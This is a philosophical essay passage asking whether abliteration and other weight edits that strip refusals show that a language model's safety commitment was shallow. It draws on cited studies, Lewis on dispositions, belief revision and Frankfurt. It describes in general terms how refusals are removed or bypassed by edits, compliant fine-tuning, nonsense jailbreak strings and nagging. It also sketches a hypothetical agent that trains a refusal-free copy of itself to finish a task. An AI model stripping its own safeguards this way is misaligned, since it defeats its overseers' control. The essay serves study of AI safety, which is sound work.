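Researchers usually look for side effects with tests of ability, and on these tests the edits that remove refusals seem to have fairly few. But the OLMo-7B result shows that someone who uses only multiple-choice questions can badly underestimate the damage. With two weights missing, the model could hardly predict ordinary text, yet it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, because picking the likeliest of four answers is easier than writing.

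*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested models' inclinations instead of their abilities. "Abliteration" is a popular name for weight edits that remove refusals. The models had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the coming week. Because this is close to a coin flip, no model can do well at it, so a consistent difference between two models given the same evidence is a difference in inclination.

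The study covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks between March and July 2026. It used two model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, each in its original form and in a version that the same outside editor had altered to remove refusals. All four models received the same analysts' notes and the same transcript of a debate about each share. Each model made five predictions per share per week, for 5,400 per model and 21,600 in total.

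The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original did (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). For Qwen, the difference was 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7). The edited and original models saw the same market, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen), so a rising market doesn't explain it. The original models never refused in 10,800 predictions, so the edit didn't reveal an opinion that refusals had been hiding. The edit doesn't seem to have broken the models either. The edited models always returned answers in the right format, and Qwen followed the detailed instructions as well as before.

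Some other changes differed between the families. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. The original Qwen chose to predict one week ahead about 95% of the time and the edited one about 55%, while both Gemma models nearly always chose one week. When the models had to write a sentence against their own decision, both edited versions wrote more but used fewer words expressing doubt or risk. Fafuła calls the shifts "collateral damage" and argues that confidence would have risen in both families if the edit had simply made the models less inhibited.

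The evidence has clear limits. The study is a draft by one independent researcher and covers two model families, one editor, one task and one language, Polish. All the models played the same role, a fund's research director. Fafuła preregistered three predictions, and the results confirmed only the one about optimism. Another concerned very low confidence, which hardly ever occurred in any of the models. The third concerned the language of doubt, and Fafuła finalized the list of words to count only after collecting the data.

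A more serious gap for the present question is that the study has no control edit of similar size that leaves the refusals in place. Perhaps any edit of that size would make these models more optimistic. Even so, the results count against the strict claim that the edit leaves the rest of the model unaffected. The rest could still be mostly unaffected, but that would support only the weaker conclusion that the commitment was mostly not integrated.

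### More than one kind of refusal

Whether an edit is selective also depends on what it is meant to remove. Joad and colleagues compared eleven directions for different kinds of refusal, each derived from its own set of prompts. They measured the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

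They then suppressed the direction for safety refusals while the models were running. Most refusals of harmful requests disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Suppressing that direction on a pool of requests of all kinds turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers. Suppressing a component common to all kinds of refusal turned between 69.5% and 87.1% into answers, depending on the model. The 14.1% figure is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of safety refusals. Still, both results suggest that refusal has a common core and more specialised parts.

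The results of strengthening the directions support this picture. Whichever direction the researchers strengthened, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, by similar amounts. The main difference was in how they refused. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, another produced brief expressions of confusion, and others produced moral disapproval. The study tested three models with seven to nine billion weights, and Joad and colleagues don't claim that larger models work the same way.

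These findings could support or weaken the argument from selective edits. If an edit removes safety refusals but leaves many other refusals, it is more selective than the single-direction account implied. If it removes the common core, the model may also stop responding that it can't see a picture or doesn't understand a question. That would be a real loss that most ability tests wouldn't detect.

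Having several directions may make refusal harder to remove completely, but it doesn't in itself make refusal more integrated. The same is true of backup features. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses the features that normally produce refusal.

### Integration or an imprecise edit

If removing refusals did cause the extra optimism in Fafuła's edited models, one possible explanation is that caution about harmful requests and caution about share prices share a mechanism, so a model can't lose one without losing some of the other. Refusal would then be partly integrated, and by the argument's own standard the commitment would have some depth. Another is that the two kinds of caution have separate mechanisms that lie close together in the model's activations, and the edit was too crude to remove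 one without affecting the other.

A single edit can't distinguish these explanations. A clumsy edit to an entirely separate mechanism would also have side effects, so if every side effect counted as evidence of integration, clumsier edits would make a commitment look deeper.

To tell whether the shift comes from an imprecise edit or from integration, researchers would need to vary the edit. In a hypothetical example, a first edit removes 95 of 100 refusals and raises optimism by 12 points. If a more careful edit removes the same 95 and raises optimism by only 1 point, most of the original shift came from imprecision. If many editors try different methods and none can get the shift below 10 points without the refusals coming back, integration is the better explanation. Control edits of the same size would show how much of the shift any comparable disturbance would cause.

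Fafuła's results don't clearly favour either explanation. A shared mechanism for caution would explain why optimism rose in both families, but so would a general increase in agreeableness or positivity, which the study can't rule out. Confidence changed in opposite directions, which looks more like damage to whatever lies near refusal in each model. Fafuła suggests measuring how much the refusal direction in each model overlaps with a direction for optimism or caution. A large overlap would make the side effects less surprising, but it wouldn't decide between the explanations, because a finer edit might still separate the two directions.

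One clean edit, which removes the refusals and leaves everything else alone, would be enough to show that refusal was separable, even if earlier edits were messier. Fafuła's study therefore counts against two particular edits but doesn't show that a clean one is impossible. But it is also hard to establish that an edit is clean, since "everything else" includes far more behaviour than anyone can test. Someone who had checked the edited Qwen only for valid answers and for how well it followed instructions would have found nothing wrong with it.

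## Whether an edit exposes, suppresses or destroys a commitment

Even if someone found a perfectly clean edit, we would still have to work out what we can infer about the original model from the edited one, which would no longer refuse. Philosophers have studied versions of this problem with simpler objects, mostly drinking glasses and electrical wires.

### Fragile glasses

A model's commitment is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that is never dropped. It concerns what the model would do in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A model can therefore be committed to refusing to forge passports even if nobody ever asks for one.

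Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) thinks such dispositions show that the simple conditional analysis is false. That analysis defines a fragile glass, for example, as one that would break if struck. C. B. Martin published a counterexample in 1994. On this analysis, a wire is live if it would conduct electricity when a conductor touched it. Martin imagined connecting a live wire to a machine, an "electro-fink", that detects any contact and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but it wouldn't conduct if something did. Lewis points out that a fast circuit breaker does almost the same job.

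Lewis's own example is a glass that a sorcerer likes. The sorcerer does nothing to it, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it before it can break. Lewis concludes that the glass is fragile because it is physically identical to the other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile.

A disposition can also fail to show while the thing still has it. Johnston, in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), describes a glass cup with packing inside. When a cup shatters, a few bonds break first, then the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup survives a knock. The cup is still fragile, but Johnston says the packing masks its fragility. A mask blocks the effect of the cup's structure without changing the structure, whereas the sorcerer's spell changes it.

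Lewis calls that structure the causal basis of the glass's fragility, the property that would combine with a blow to make it break. In his improved analysis, slightly simplified, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property B that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the thing kept B long enough. An intrinsic property is one that belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. The sorcerer's glass passes this test because it would break if someone struck it and its structure stayed as it was.

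The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that the packed cup keeps its structure and still doesn't break, so the analysis seems to imply that the cup isn't fragile. Lewis responds by specifying the stimulus more precisely. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill and that its antidote masks this disposition, or that the poison is disposed to kill when taken without its antidote. He suspects that these are two ways of describing the same facts.

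Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, disagrees with Lewis about the sorcerer's glass. He thinks the glass isn't disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer would stop it from breaking, and a thing's surroundings generally affect what it is disposed to do. For example, a match in Hájek's kitchen is disposed to light, but an identical match in a vacuum is not. He still accepts that the sorcerer's glass is fragile, so he thinks the philosophers' formula, "disposed to break when struck", fails to capture what "fragile" means.

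### What an edit tests

For a model, the stimulus is a harmful request, the response is a refusal, and the causal basis is whatever in the weights makes the model refuse. To apply Lewis's analysis, we would make the request while the model kept that basis. An editor who removes refusals takes away the basis before making the request, so the edited model's answer can't count against the claim that the original model was disposed to refuse.

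This case is easier than the sorcerer's glass. The sorcerer acts when the glass is struck, but an editor usually finishes the edit before anyone makes a request. Before the edit, the model would have refused, so even the simple conditional analysis gives the right answer about the model at that time.

Manufacturers temper ordinary glass by heating it and then quickly cooling its surfaces, which makes it much tougher. If a tempered sheet survives a hammer blow, that doesn't show that it wasn't fragile before tempering, or that its fragility was only superficial. Lewis writes that "dispositions come and go" and briefly mentions a similar case, in which glass-blowers treat a new joint with heat to make it less fragile.

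Lewis's requirement that the basis be intrinsic also explains why a separate filter doesn't give a model a commitment. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because his very big brother would defend him. The dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. Similarly, if a model would help with anything but a filter blocks its harmful answers, the disposition to block them belongs to the filter.

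The distinction between masking a disposition and changing its basis is harder to draw for a model than for a cup. Suppressing refusal in a model's activations while it runs leaves the weights alone, so it resembles packing a fragile cup, which protects the cup without making it less fragile. Building the same suppression into the weights changes the model itself, yet the two versions can give the same answers to the same requests. The claim that the commitment survives in the first case but not the second depends on where the model ends and its surroundings begin, which is partly a matter of convention for a computer program.

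### Strength and permanence

Tempered glass shows that a disposition can be real before someone removes it. A person who infers shallowness from a weight edit can accept this, because calling a commitment shallow doesn't deny that it was real. By "shallow" they may mean that the model could easily lose the basis of the commitment.

This is a fair reply, and Lewis's framework can accommodate it. A model disposed to refuse harmful requests may also be disposed to stop refusing them when someone changes a few of its weights. It has this second disposition before anyone edits it, and the disposition depends on how the model is built. The edit is a good test of the second disposition, but it doesn't test how the model is disposed to respond to harmful requests while its weights stay the same.

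So we have to separate a disposition's strength from its permanence. Its strength is how reliably the stimulus produces the response, and its permanence is how hard its basis is to remove. Ordinary comparisons such as "this glass is more fragile than that one" suggest that dispositions come in degrees. Hájek describes a fragile glass with only a 90% chance of breaking when struck, and another with one strong spot where a blow would do no harm.

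Suppose one kind of glass breaks 90 times out of 100 when struck, and another kind, with a different composition, breaks 40 times. A few minutes of heat treatment would toughen the first kind, but nothing would toughen the second. The first kind is more fragile, but the fragility of the second is more lasting. Similarly, a man made irascible by months of noisy neighbours might lose his temper at every provocation, then calm down completely within a week of moving house. He was very irascible before he moved, even though it didn't take much to change him.

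A model's robustness to inputs measures how strong its disposition to refuse is, while its resistance to edits measures how permanent that disposition is, so it's a mistake to infer from an easy edit that the disposition was weak. If "deep" means "permanent", the edit does show that the commitment was shallow, but more or less by definition. We would still need a reason to prefer that meaning, which someone who has to trust a model that strangers can edit may have.

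Permanence can mean either that a disposition lasts or that its basis does, and a disposition can outlast its basis. Lewis imagines a glass that, when struck, would lose one basis for its fragility and immediately gain another. It would break, but because of a property it didn't have before the blow. The dormant backup features that Joad and colleagues mention might work similarly, so that the model would still refuse after the edit, but through a partly different internal mechanism.

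### Three readings of an edited model

The tempered-glass argument assumes that the edit removed the basis of the commitment. If the edited model now helps to forge a passport, that behaviour doesn't show that the basis is gone, because it has at least three possible explanations.

On the exposure reading, the edit removes a thin layer and reveals what the model was like all along. On the suppression reading, the model still has the value, but the edit stops it from leading to refusals. On the destruction reading, the model had the value and the edit removed it. The predictions in the table are a rough reconstruction.

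| Reading | What to expect of the original model | What to expect of the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | It refuses requests that resemble its safety training, but the value has little influence elsewhere | It behaves roughly as the base model did before safety training |
| Suppression | The value affects refusals and other behaviour | It complies, but the value still affects other behaviour, such as its warnings and recommendations |
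| Destruction | The value affects refusals and other behaviour | It complies, and the value no longer affects anything it does |

An edited model would look rather similar whether the edit exposed a lack of commitment or destroyed a real one. The two explanations differ mostly in whether the original model had the commitment. Testing the edited model can't settle that, so showing that an edit exposed a lack of commitment requires evidence from the original model.

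### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Early support for the exposure reading came from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability that a model already has, alters it slightly, or strengthens a different ability that does the job instead. This is hard to tell in a real language model because nobody has a full list of what the model can do, so they mainly used small models with artificial tasks.

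In one task, the model could already count one letter in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the training strings, they made the two counts differ by a fixed amount. Suppose the model can count *a*s and is being trained to count *b*s, and every training string has exactly three more *b*s than *a*s. The model could learn to count *b*s, or it could keep counting *a*s and add 3. Both methods give the right answer throughout training, but on a new string with five *a*s and six *b*s, the shortcut gives 8 instead of 6.

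Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically left the old ability in place and added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. If the old ability is *f* and the wrapper is *g* (for example, "add 3"), the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). They could often remove the wrapper by deleting a few weights or nodes, and the model then went back to its old task. A simple probe could still recover the old answer from the fine-tuned model's activations, and a little further training brought the old behaviour back. The old behaviour also returned in models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They warned that developers might accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" while fine-tuning it for something unrelated.

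These experiments tested abilities, not values, and the researchers had deliberately planted the shortcut. Even if safety training does produce a wrapper in large models, that would not by itself make the commitment superficial, because a real property can depend on a thin outer layer. Tempered glass, for example, is tough because of a compressed layer at its surface, even though a deep enough scratch will shatter the whole sheet.

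"Add 3" looks superficial because it gives wrong answers when the pattern in the training strings no longer holds. We find that out by giving the intact model new strings. Deleting weights shows where the wrapper is and how easily it can be removed, but a wrapper that counted *b*s correctly in every string might be just as easy to remove. The evidence that most resembles evidence of a shallow commitment therefore comes from testing whether the wrapper still works on new strings, which requires no edit.

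Later work supports part of the wrapper account. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote Jain and colleagues and reason that if fine-tuning only covers up an ability, one that the model never acquired should be much harder to bring out. Instead of relying on safety training, they filtered text related to dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, whereas existing methods of safety training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can revive an ability quickly only if it is already there, though the experiment tested knowledge rather than commitment.

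Anyone who says that an edit exposes something must also say what it exposes, since base models don't help with every request. If the edit only uncovers the base model, compliance should return to about the base model's level. Suppose a base model helps with 35 of 100 harmful requests, its chat version with 2, and the edited chat version with 95. The edit has then done more than undo the safety training. It may have removed some reluctance the model picked up in pre-training, although the chat version's general training in following instructions could also explain part of the gap between 35 and 95.

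### Judging harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the suppression reading its best support. It tests whether recognising a harmful request and deciding to refuse it are the same thing inside three chat models (Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B).

A chat model's input contains fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Zhao and colleagues examined the activations at the last token of the message and at the last of the markers that follow it. The model has processed the whole request by both points, but without the markers, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

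The models normally refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the informative cases are their mistakes. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a financial trading strategy. For each mistake, the researchers checked whether the activations were closer to those for typical harmful requests that the model refused or typical harmless ones that it accepted. At the end of the message, the mistakes mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, but after the markers they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

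Zhao and colleagues then found one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Pushing the activations along either direction could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

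Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that classifies a request as harmful therefore has to give the answer that sounds like agreement. An unmodified model should answer "No" for a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room.

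For harmless requests, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, pushing against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but pushing against the refusal direction didn't. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change the model's judgment of whether a request is harmful, while the refusal direction changes how much its reply sounds like a refusal, regardless of the question.

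The comparison was slightly uneven. The researchers applied the refusal direction to the whole input, including the markers, because applying it only to the request had almost no effect. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

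Harm recognition also varied more than refusal across kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for refusal. When the researchers tried to make requests of this kind look harmless to the model, the matching direction made it answer "No" every time, but the direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time. If many kinds of recognition feed into one fairly uniform refusal, an edit could remove the refusal without changing the recognition.

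Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on between 50 and 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that they hadn't seen in training, yet their internal scores for how harmful those requests were barely changed, even with 400 examples. The models also kept the capacity to refuse. A refusal direction taken from them after fine-tuning still made them refuse harmless requests, though it became slightly less effective as the number of examples grew. The training seems to have mainly weakened the connection between judging a request harmful and refusing it.

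Fine-tuning differs from a direct edit, but Reblitz-Richardson's finding that moral judgement barely changed when refusal was suppressed in OLMo-3 supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and warn that it may not carry over to larger models. Their harm score is also fairly crude. Used as a detector, it identified 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. The claim that a model complies while "knowing" better is therefore better supported for requests on average than for any particular request.

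The suppression reading faces another difficulty. Zhao and colleagues didn't test base models, and a model could easily learn from ordinary text which acts people consider harmful. If the recognition was there before safety training, the exposure reading predicts its survival.

### Recognising harm and caring about it

Zhao and colleagues describe the harm score as the model's "belief". Even if the word is apt, believing that something is harmful is different from caring about it. A good fraudster knows better than most people which schemes will hurt their victims, but doesn't care. An edited model might register that a request is harmful as just another fact about it, like its being in French, and still help. The same gap appears in people, if some patients keep their moral knowledge after brain damage but no longer act on it.

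For recognition of harm to be part of a commitment, it has to affect what the model does. In the original models it apparently did, since strengthening it could cause refusals. After fine-tuning, the models resemble a glass in an example from Lewis, which would break only if it had two properties, B and B′, but has only B. The glass has part of a basis for fragility, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a model that recognises harm but has lost whatever turned recognition into refusal is no longer disposed to refuse.

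A supporter of the suppression reading might say that the fine-tuning masks a disposition the model still has, like the packing in the cup. But the packing is separate from the cup, whereas whatever stops the fine-tuned model from refusing is in its own weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal. The usual view is that an object lacks a disposition if something in the object would itself prevent the response. Ashwell argued in 2010 that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones too, according to an abstract listed in Bates College's *2025 Promotion and Tenure Awardees*. If the usual view is right, a model that complies because of its edited weights can't have a merely suppressed disposition to refuse.

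The edited model could still have a suppressed value if the value amounts to more than refusing. To find out, we would need to see what it does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. For example, a tester might ask it to plan a cheap renovation in which the cheapest option would expose the builders to asbestos. Suppose it mentioned the danger in 90 of 100 such plans before the edit. If it still does so in 88, the value has probably survived and only the refusals have gone. If it mentions the danger in only 5, but still says when asked that exposing builders to asbestos is wrong, it has kept the judgement but lost most of what made it a value.

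The second result would support the destruction reading, unless the warnings were lost as a side effect of a clumsy edit. But destroying a value is little evidence of how deep it was, just as the strength of tempered glass is little evidence of how fragile it was before tempering. The original model's 90 warnings would still be evidence that its concern for people's safety extended beyond refusals, even after the edit removed them.

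How quickly an edited model relearns to refuse is limited evidence of whether its value survived the edit. Fast relearning might mean that the value was there all along, but it might also occur in a model that cares about nothing. If the model can still recognize harm and is still able to refuse, a few examples might be enough to reconnect the two, and the new refusals could have a different basis from the old ones.

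## Robustness to inputs as the standard

Because an edited model's behaviour has so many possible explanations, it makes sense to look for depth in how the original model responds when people push it to break its commitment. This is the standard of robustness to inputs, and the best argument for it is based on what commitments are for.

People make commitments because they expect to be tested. A man who promises his family that he will stop gambling knows that friends will invite him to the casino, that he will have bad weeks, and that he'll think of clever arguments for one last bet. If he still isn't gambling after ten years, the promise has worked. A language model is tested through text. A user might argue that a forged passport would save a refugee's life, repeat the request for forty messages, or offer a reward for compliance. So if a commitment's depth depends on how well it serves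 its purpose, we should measure how well the model's refusals hold as the inputs vary.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) similarly argue that to trust another agent, we need the way it acts on one set of reasons to help us predict how it would act on others. We can test this directly by varying the inputs.

A more practical argument is that people using a model through an API can control only its inputs. If a bank's customers talk to a closed model, its resistance to weight editing doesn't matter to them unless someone obtains the weights or changes them through the provider. This is true, but it concerns how dependable the refusals are more than how deep the commitment is. Publishing the weights wouldn't make the commitment shallower. Anyone who wants input robustness to measure depth therefore needs the argument from purpose as well.

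### What new information dislodges

The theory of belief revision has a formal counterpart to this way of measuring depth. The theory describes how a rational agent should change its beliefs after learning something that conflicts with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the standard model dates from 1985, and two of its three developers had earlier worked together on how legal codes change.

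*Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1988) ranks beliefs by how firmly an agent holds them. Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* explains that belief B is more entrenched than belief A if the agent, on learning that they are not both true, would keep B and give up A. The ranking is transitive. If A implies B, then B is at least as entrenched as A, because a consistent agent can't give up B and keep A. When the agent has to give something up, the rule is to give up the beliefs "having the lowest degrees of epistemic entrenchment".

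For example, Ana believes that the museum closes on Mondays and that today is Monday. A friend who has checked tells her that these can't both be true, but not which is false. Ana is surer of the museum's hours than of the date, so she concludes that it isn't Monday. Her belief about the hours was more entrenched. She also believed that today was a weekday, which must be true if it's Monday. That belief was at least as entrenched as the one about Monday, and she may well keep it and decide that today is Tuesday.

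Rott shows that the rule is less simple than it sounds. In an invented example with the same structure as his, Ana believes that the bakery's lights are on and that no film crew is working there. The table ranks the four possibilities by how much each would surprise her.

| Lights | Film crew | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| On | No | 0 (what she believes) |
| Off | No | 1 |
| On | Yes | 2 |
| Off | Yes | 3 |

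A belief's entrenchment is the surprise value of the least surprising possibility in which it is false. "The lights are on" scores 1, because the lights could easily be off. "If the lights are on, there is no film crew" scores 2, because it is false only if the lights are on and a crew is there. Suppose Ana learns that a crew is there. The least surprising possibility with a crew has the lights on, so she still believes the lights are on and gives up the conditional, even though the conditional scored higher.

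Rott thinks the problem is the slogan people use to sum up the theory, which is wrong as it stands, and not the theory itself. The slogan does hold when the new information is exactly that the two beliefs aren't both true. The friend at the museum met that condition, but the news about the film crew included more than that. A tester who wants to know whether honesty or politeness goes deeper in a model faces a similar problem. The test case has to force a choice between honesty and politeness alone, because any extra facts could reverse the result.

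Entrenchment is a respectable precedent for judging a commitment by its robustness to inputs, since it ranks beliefs by how readily a person would give them up in response to new information. If Ana forgets the museum's hours, she hasn't revised her beliefs in response to anything, so her forgetting isn't evidence that the belief was weakly entrenched.

The theory is an imperfect precedent, though. It deals with beliefs, and it assumes an agent that draws every logical consequence of what it believes. The model that used a false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another did not do this. In its usual form, the theory also assumes that the agent accepts any new information. But a model may do better to doubt a user who claims to be a police officer, so some commitments hold because the model rejects the input. Finally, the ranking is only comparative, so a model's refusals could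 be the most entrenched thing about it and still give way easily if everything else gives way even more easily.

### What an agent cannot bring itself to do

Harry Frankfurt's work on the will is closer to the subject because it deals with action. One argument in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005) starts from David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that the preference involves no logical mistake. But he says we would call a man crazy for having it, because the man is ready to make a choice we couldn't bring ourselves to make under any circumstances.

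Frankfurt calls such a choice unthinkable and the constraint behind it a volitional necessity. The person has the power and skill to do the thing, and may even believe that he ought to, but he can't go through with it, and "no reasons are good enough" to move him. Having to weigh up whether to destroy the world to save his finger would show that something was wrong with someone, even if he decided against it.

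Frankfurt's best-known example is Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other." *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* points out that backing down was neither logically nor causally impossible for Luther, and that he knew he was in one sense able to do it. *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* adds that we don't regard this kind of incapacity as a defect. The incapacity seems to give the decision more weight.

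Frankfurt's view fits the input standard well, since a volitional necessity depends on which reasons could move someone. It is also more demanding than counting refusals. Suppose two models both refuse 100 out of 100 requests to help poison a city's water, but one first spends two pages weighing the benefits. Their refusal rates are the same, but on Frankfurt's view the deliberation would count against the model that weighed the benefits, at least if its written reasoning reflects how it decides.

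Frankfurt also separates volitional necessity from addiction and compulsion, which can be even more relentless. The addict gives in unwillingly to a force he experiences as external. Someone who acts from love, in Frankfurt's broad sense of caring about a thing for its own sake, wholeheartedly endorses what he can't help doing. So steady behaviour isn't enough for commitment in his sense. A model that refuses any question containing the word "kill" is steady, but its refusals look more like a tic than a commitment. It isn't clear what it would take for a model to endorse its own refusals, and counting them won't show whether it does.

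Whether a successful weight edit shows that a commitment wasn't necessary depends on whose powers the necessity is relative to. It does show this if a necessary commitment must be one that nobody could remove, but Frankfurt fairly clearly doesn't require that. He says that our more personal loves are outside our direct voluntary control, but that they depend on our makeup and experience, and "they can be changed". Love comes and goes within a single life, and precautions or therapies may influence whether it lasts. He does describe some constraints as unchanging, such as the inability of any rational person to pursue misery for its own sake, but he says that we suppose "rightly or wrongly" that the deepest features of human nature can't change.

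Alfred Mele's idea of an unsheddable value has the same restriction. Mele (2013), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting*, explains that a value is unsheddable for an agent over a period of time if, very roughly, the agent can neither eradicate nor significantly weaken it during that time. The article discusses stories in which brainwashing radically reverses someone's values. A value can meet Mele's definition even if a brainwasher could remove it.

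Frankfurt and Mele both allow that a commitment can be as firm as possible for the agent who has it even if a stranger with the right tools could remove it. People who deny that weight edits show a commitment is shallow need this claim. But neither Frankfurt nor Mele fully defends the input standard, because what an agent can do to its own values differs from what other people can do to them with words. A woman might be unable to give up her loyalty to a friend by deciding to, and still lose it to a persuasive liar in an evening. Frankfurt's remark about reasons covers her case better than Mele's definition does.

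Unsheddability is also too easy a standard for models to meet. An ordinary chat model cannot change its own weights, so everything those weights fix is unsheddable for it, including a tendency to use bullet points.

Frankfurt writes that a wholehearted lover can't bring himself to take steps that would make his love fade. This idea becomes more useful for a model that can run programs and has access to a copy of its own weights. Suppose the fastest way for such a model to finish a task is to train a copy of itself that doesn't refuse and hand the work over, and that it could easily do so. A model with a commitment comparable to the lover's would not remove its own refusals, even in a copy. A tester could check this by setting up the task and watching what the model does, without editing any weights.

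Some philosophers doubt that being unable to change is a good thing. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm argues that the freedom to change what one cares about is central to being a person. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues that what we care about can be autonomous without the volitional necessity Frankfurt describes. If these views are right, a commitment isn't deeper merely because nothing could change it, and a good one might change in response to good reasons.

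This affects how testers should score a model. A model that gives the lethal dose of a drug to a hospital's prescribing system but withholds it from an anonymous teenager hasn't dropped its commitment to preventing harm when it answers the hospital. A tester who counted every such difference as a failure would reward models for refusing too much. Excessive refusal is a real problem, since Nguyen and colleagues' models refused some harmless prompts after safety training.

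### Inputs that give no reason

The case so far assumes that inputs affect a model roughly as arguments and temptations affect a person, but some inputs don't. Automated searches can find strings of apparently meaningless characters that, when added to a request, get a model to comply, though they offer no identifiable reason to do so.

A flashing light can trigger a seizure in some people. The light enters through the eyes, just as a printed argument does, but we wouldn't treat the seizure as evidence about the person's convictions. Frankfurt compares obsessive thoughts and wild impulses to spasms, because they happen to a person without expressing what he really wants. He imagines suddenly wanting to kill his beloved son. On his view, this desire doesn't give him even a weak reason to do it, and if he couldn't resist it, it would control him against his will.

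Inside a model, it is even harder to separate inputs from weight edits, since a changed input and a changed weight can have the same effect on later nodes. A string that pushes the activations away from refusal may have roughly the same effect on one conversation as a weight edit has on all of them. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken refusal but leave the model's judgement of harm intact. If a weight edit is no evidence of a commitment's depth because it bypasses the model's judgement, then neither is an input that bypasses it.

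A natural response is to count only inputs that work as reasons. Testers might recognise these by checking whether the effect depends on meaning. Suppose an argument gets past a model's refusals 30 times out of 100, 27 times when reworded, and 28 times when translated into French. The argument seems to work through its meaning. A string that also succeeds 30 times, but never after someone changes four of its characters, seems to work in some other way.

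The philosophy of manipulation suggests a stricter test. Philosophers in that debate ask whether an agent still has certain capacities, and *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* includes among these the ability to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. By analogy, an input would work as a reason only if it affected the model through the model's assessment of it. A user's claim to be a nurse should then lose most of its force if she mentioned earlier that she drives a lorry. If the claim has the same effect with or without that earlier remark, the model isn't assessing it.

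The two tests give different results for pressure such as nagging. Nagging works in any language, so it passes the test of meaning, but it fails the other test because the fortieth repetition of a request gives the model nothing new to assess. A standard that excludes nagging would leave out much of what commitments are for. For example, a gambler who has promised to stop breaks his promise if he gives in because he is tired, even if he has rebutted every argument for gambling.

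Restricting the standard also has practical drawbacks. Anyone can count how often a model gives way without knowing why. To separate failures caused by reasons from failures caused by disruptions, a tester has to know how each input worked. That could require testing many rewritten versions of the input or examining the model's activations, which ordinary API users can't see. The result would also be less useful to those users, because a model could have a deep commitment by the restricted standard and still fail whenever someone pasted in the right nonsense string.

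The restriction also affects which weight changes count as fair tests, since some of them resemble reasons. Slocum and colleagues' document fine-tuning, for example, changed the weights by training on something like evidence, which makes it closer to persuasion than to zeroing a weight. Under the restricted standard, a commitment that gave way after training on arguments against it might have failed a fair test.

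The restricted version still seems to me better in principle, if only because it explains why a direct weight edit doesn't count, while the plain version just excludes edits. But it is a standard about reasons, and inputs matter only because most reasons reach an AI through them.

### How current models do on the input standard

People who defend models by pointing to their robustness to inputs have to accept the results when testers measure it, and current models fairly often abandon their commitments in response to inputs. Even if removing a commitment by weight editing doesn't show that it was shallow, the commitment still hasn't been shown to be deep.

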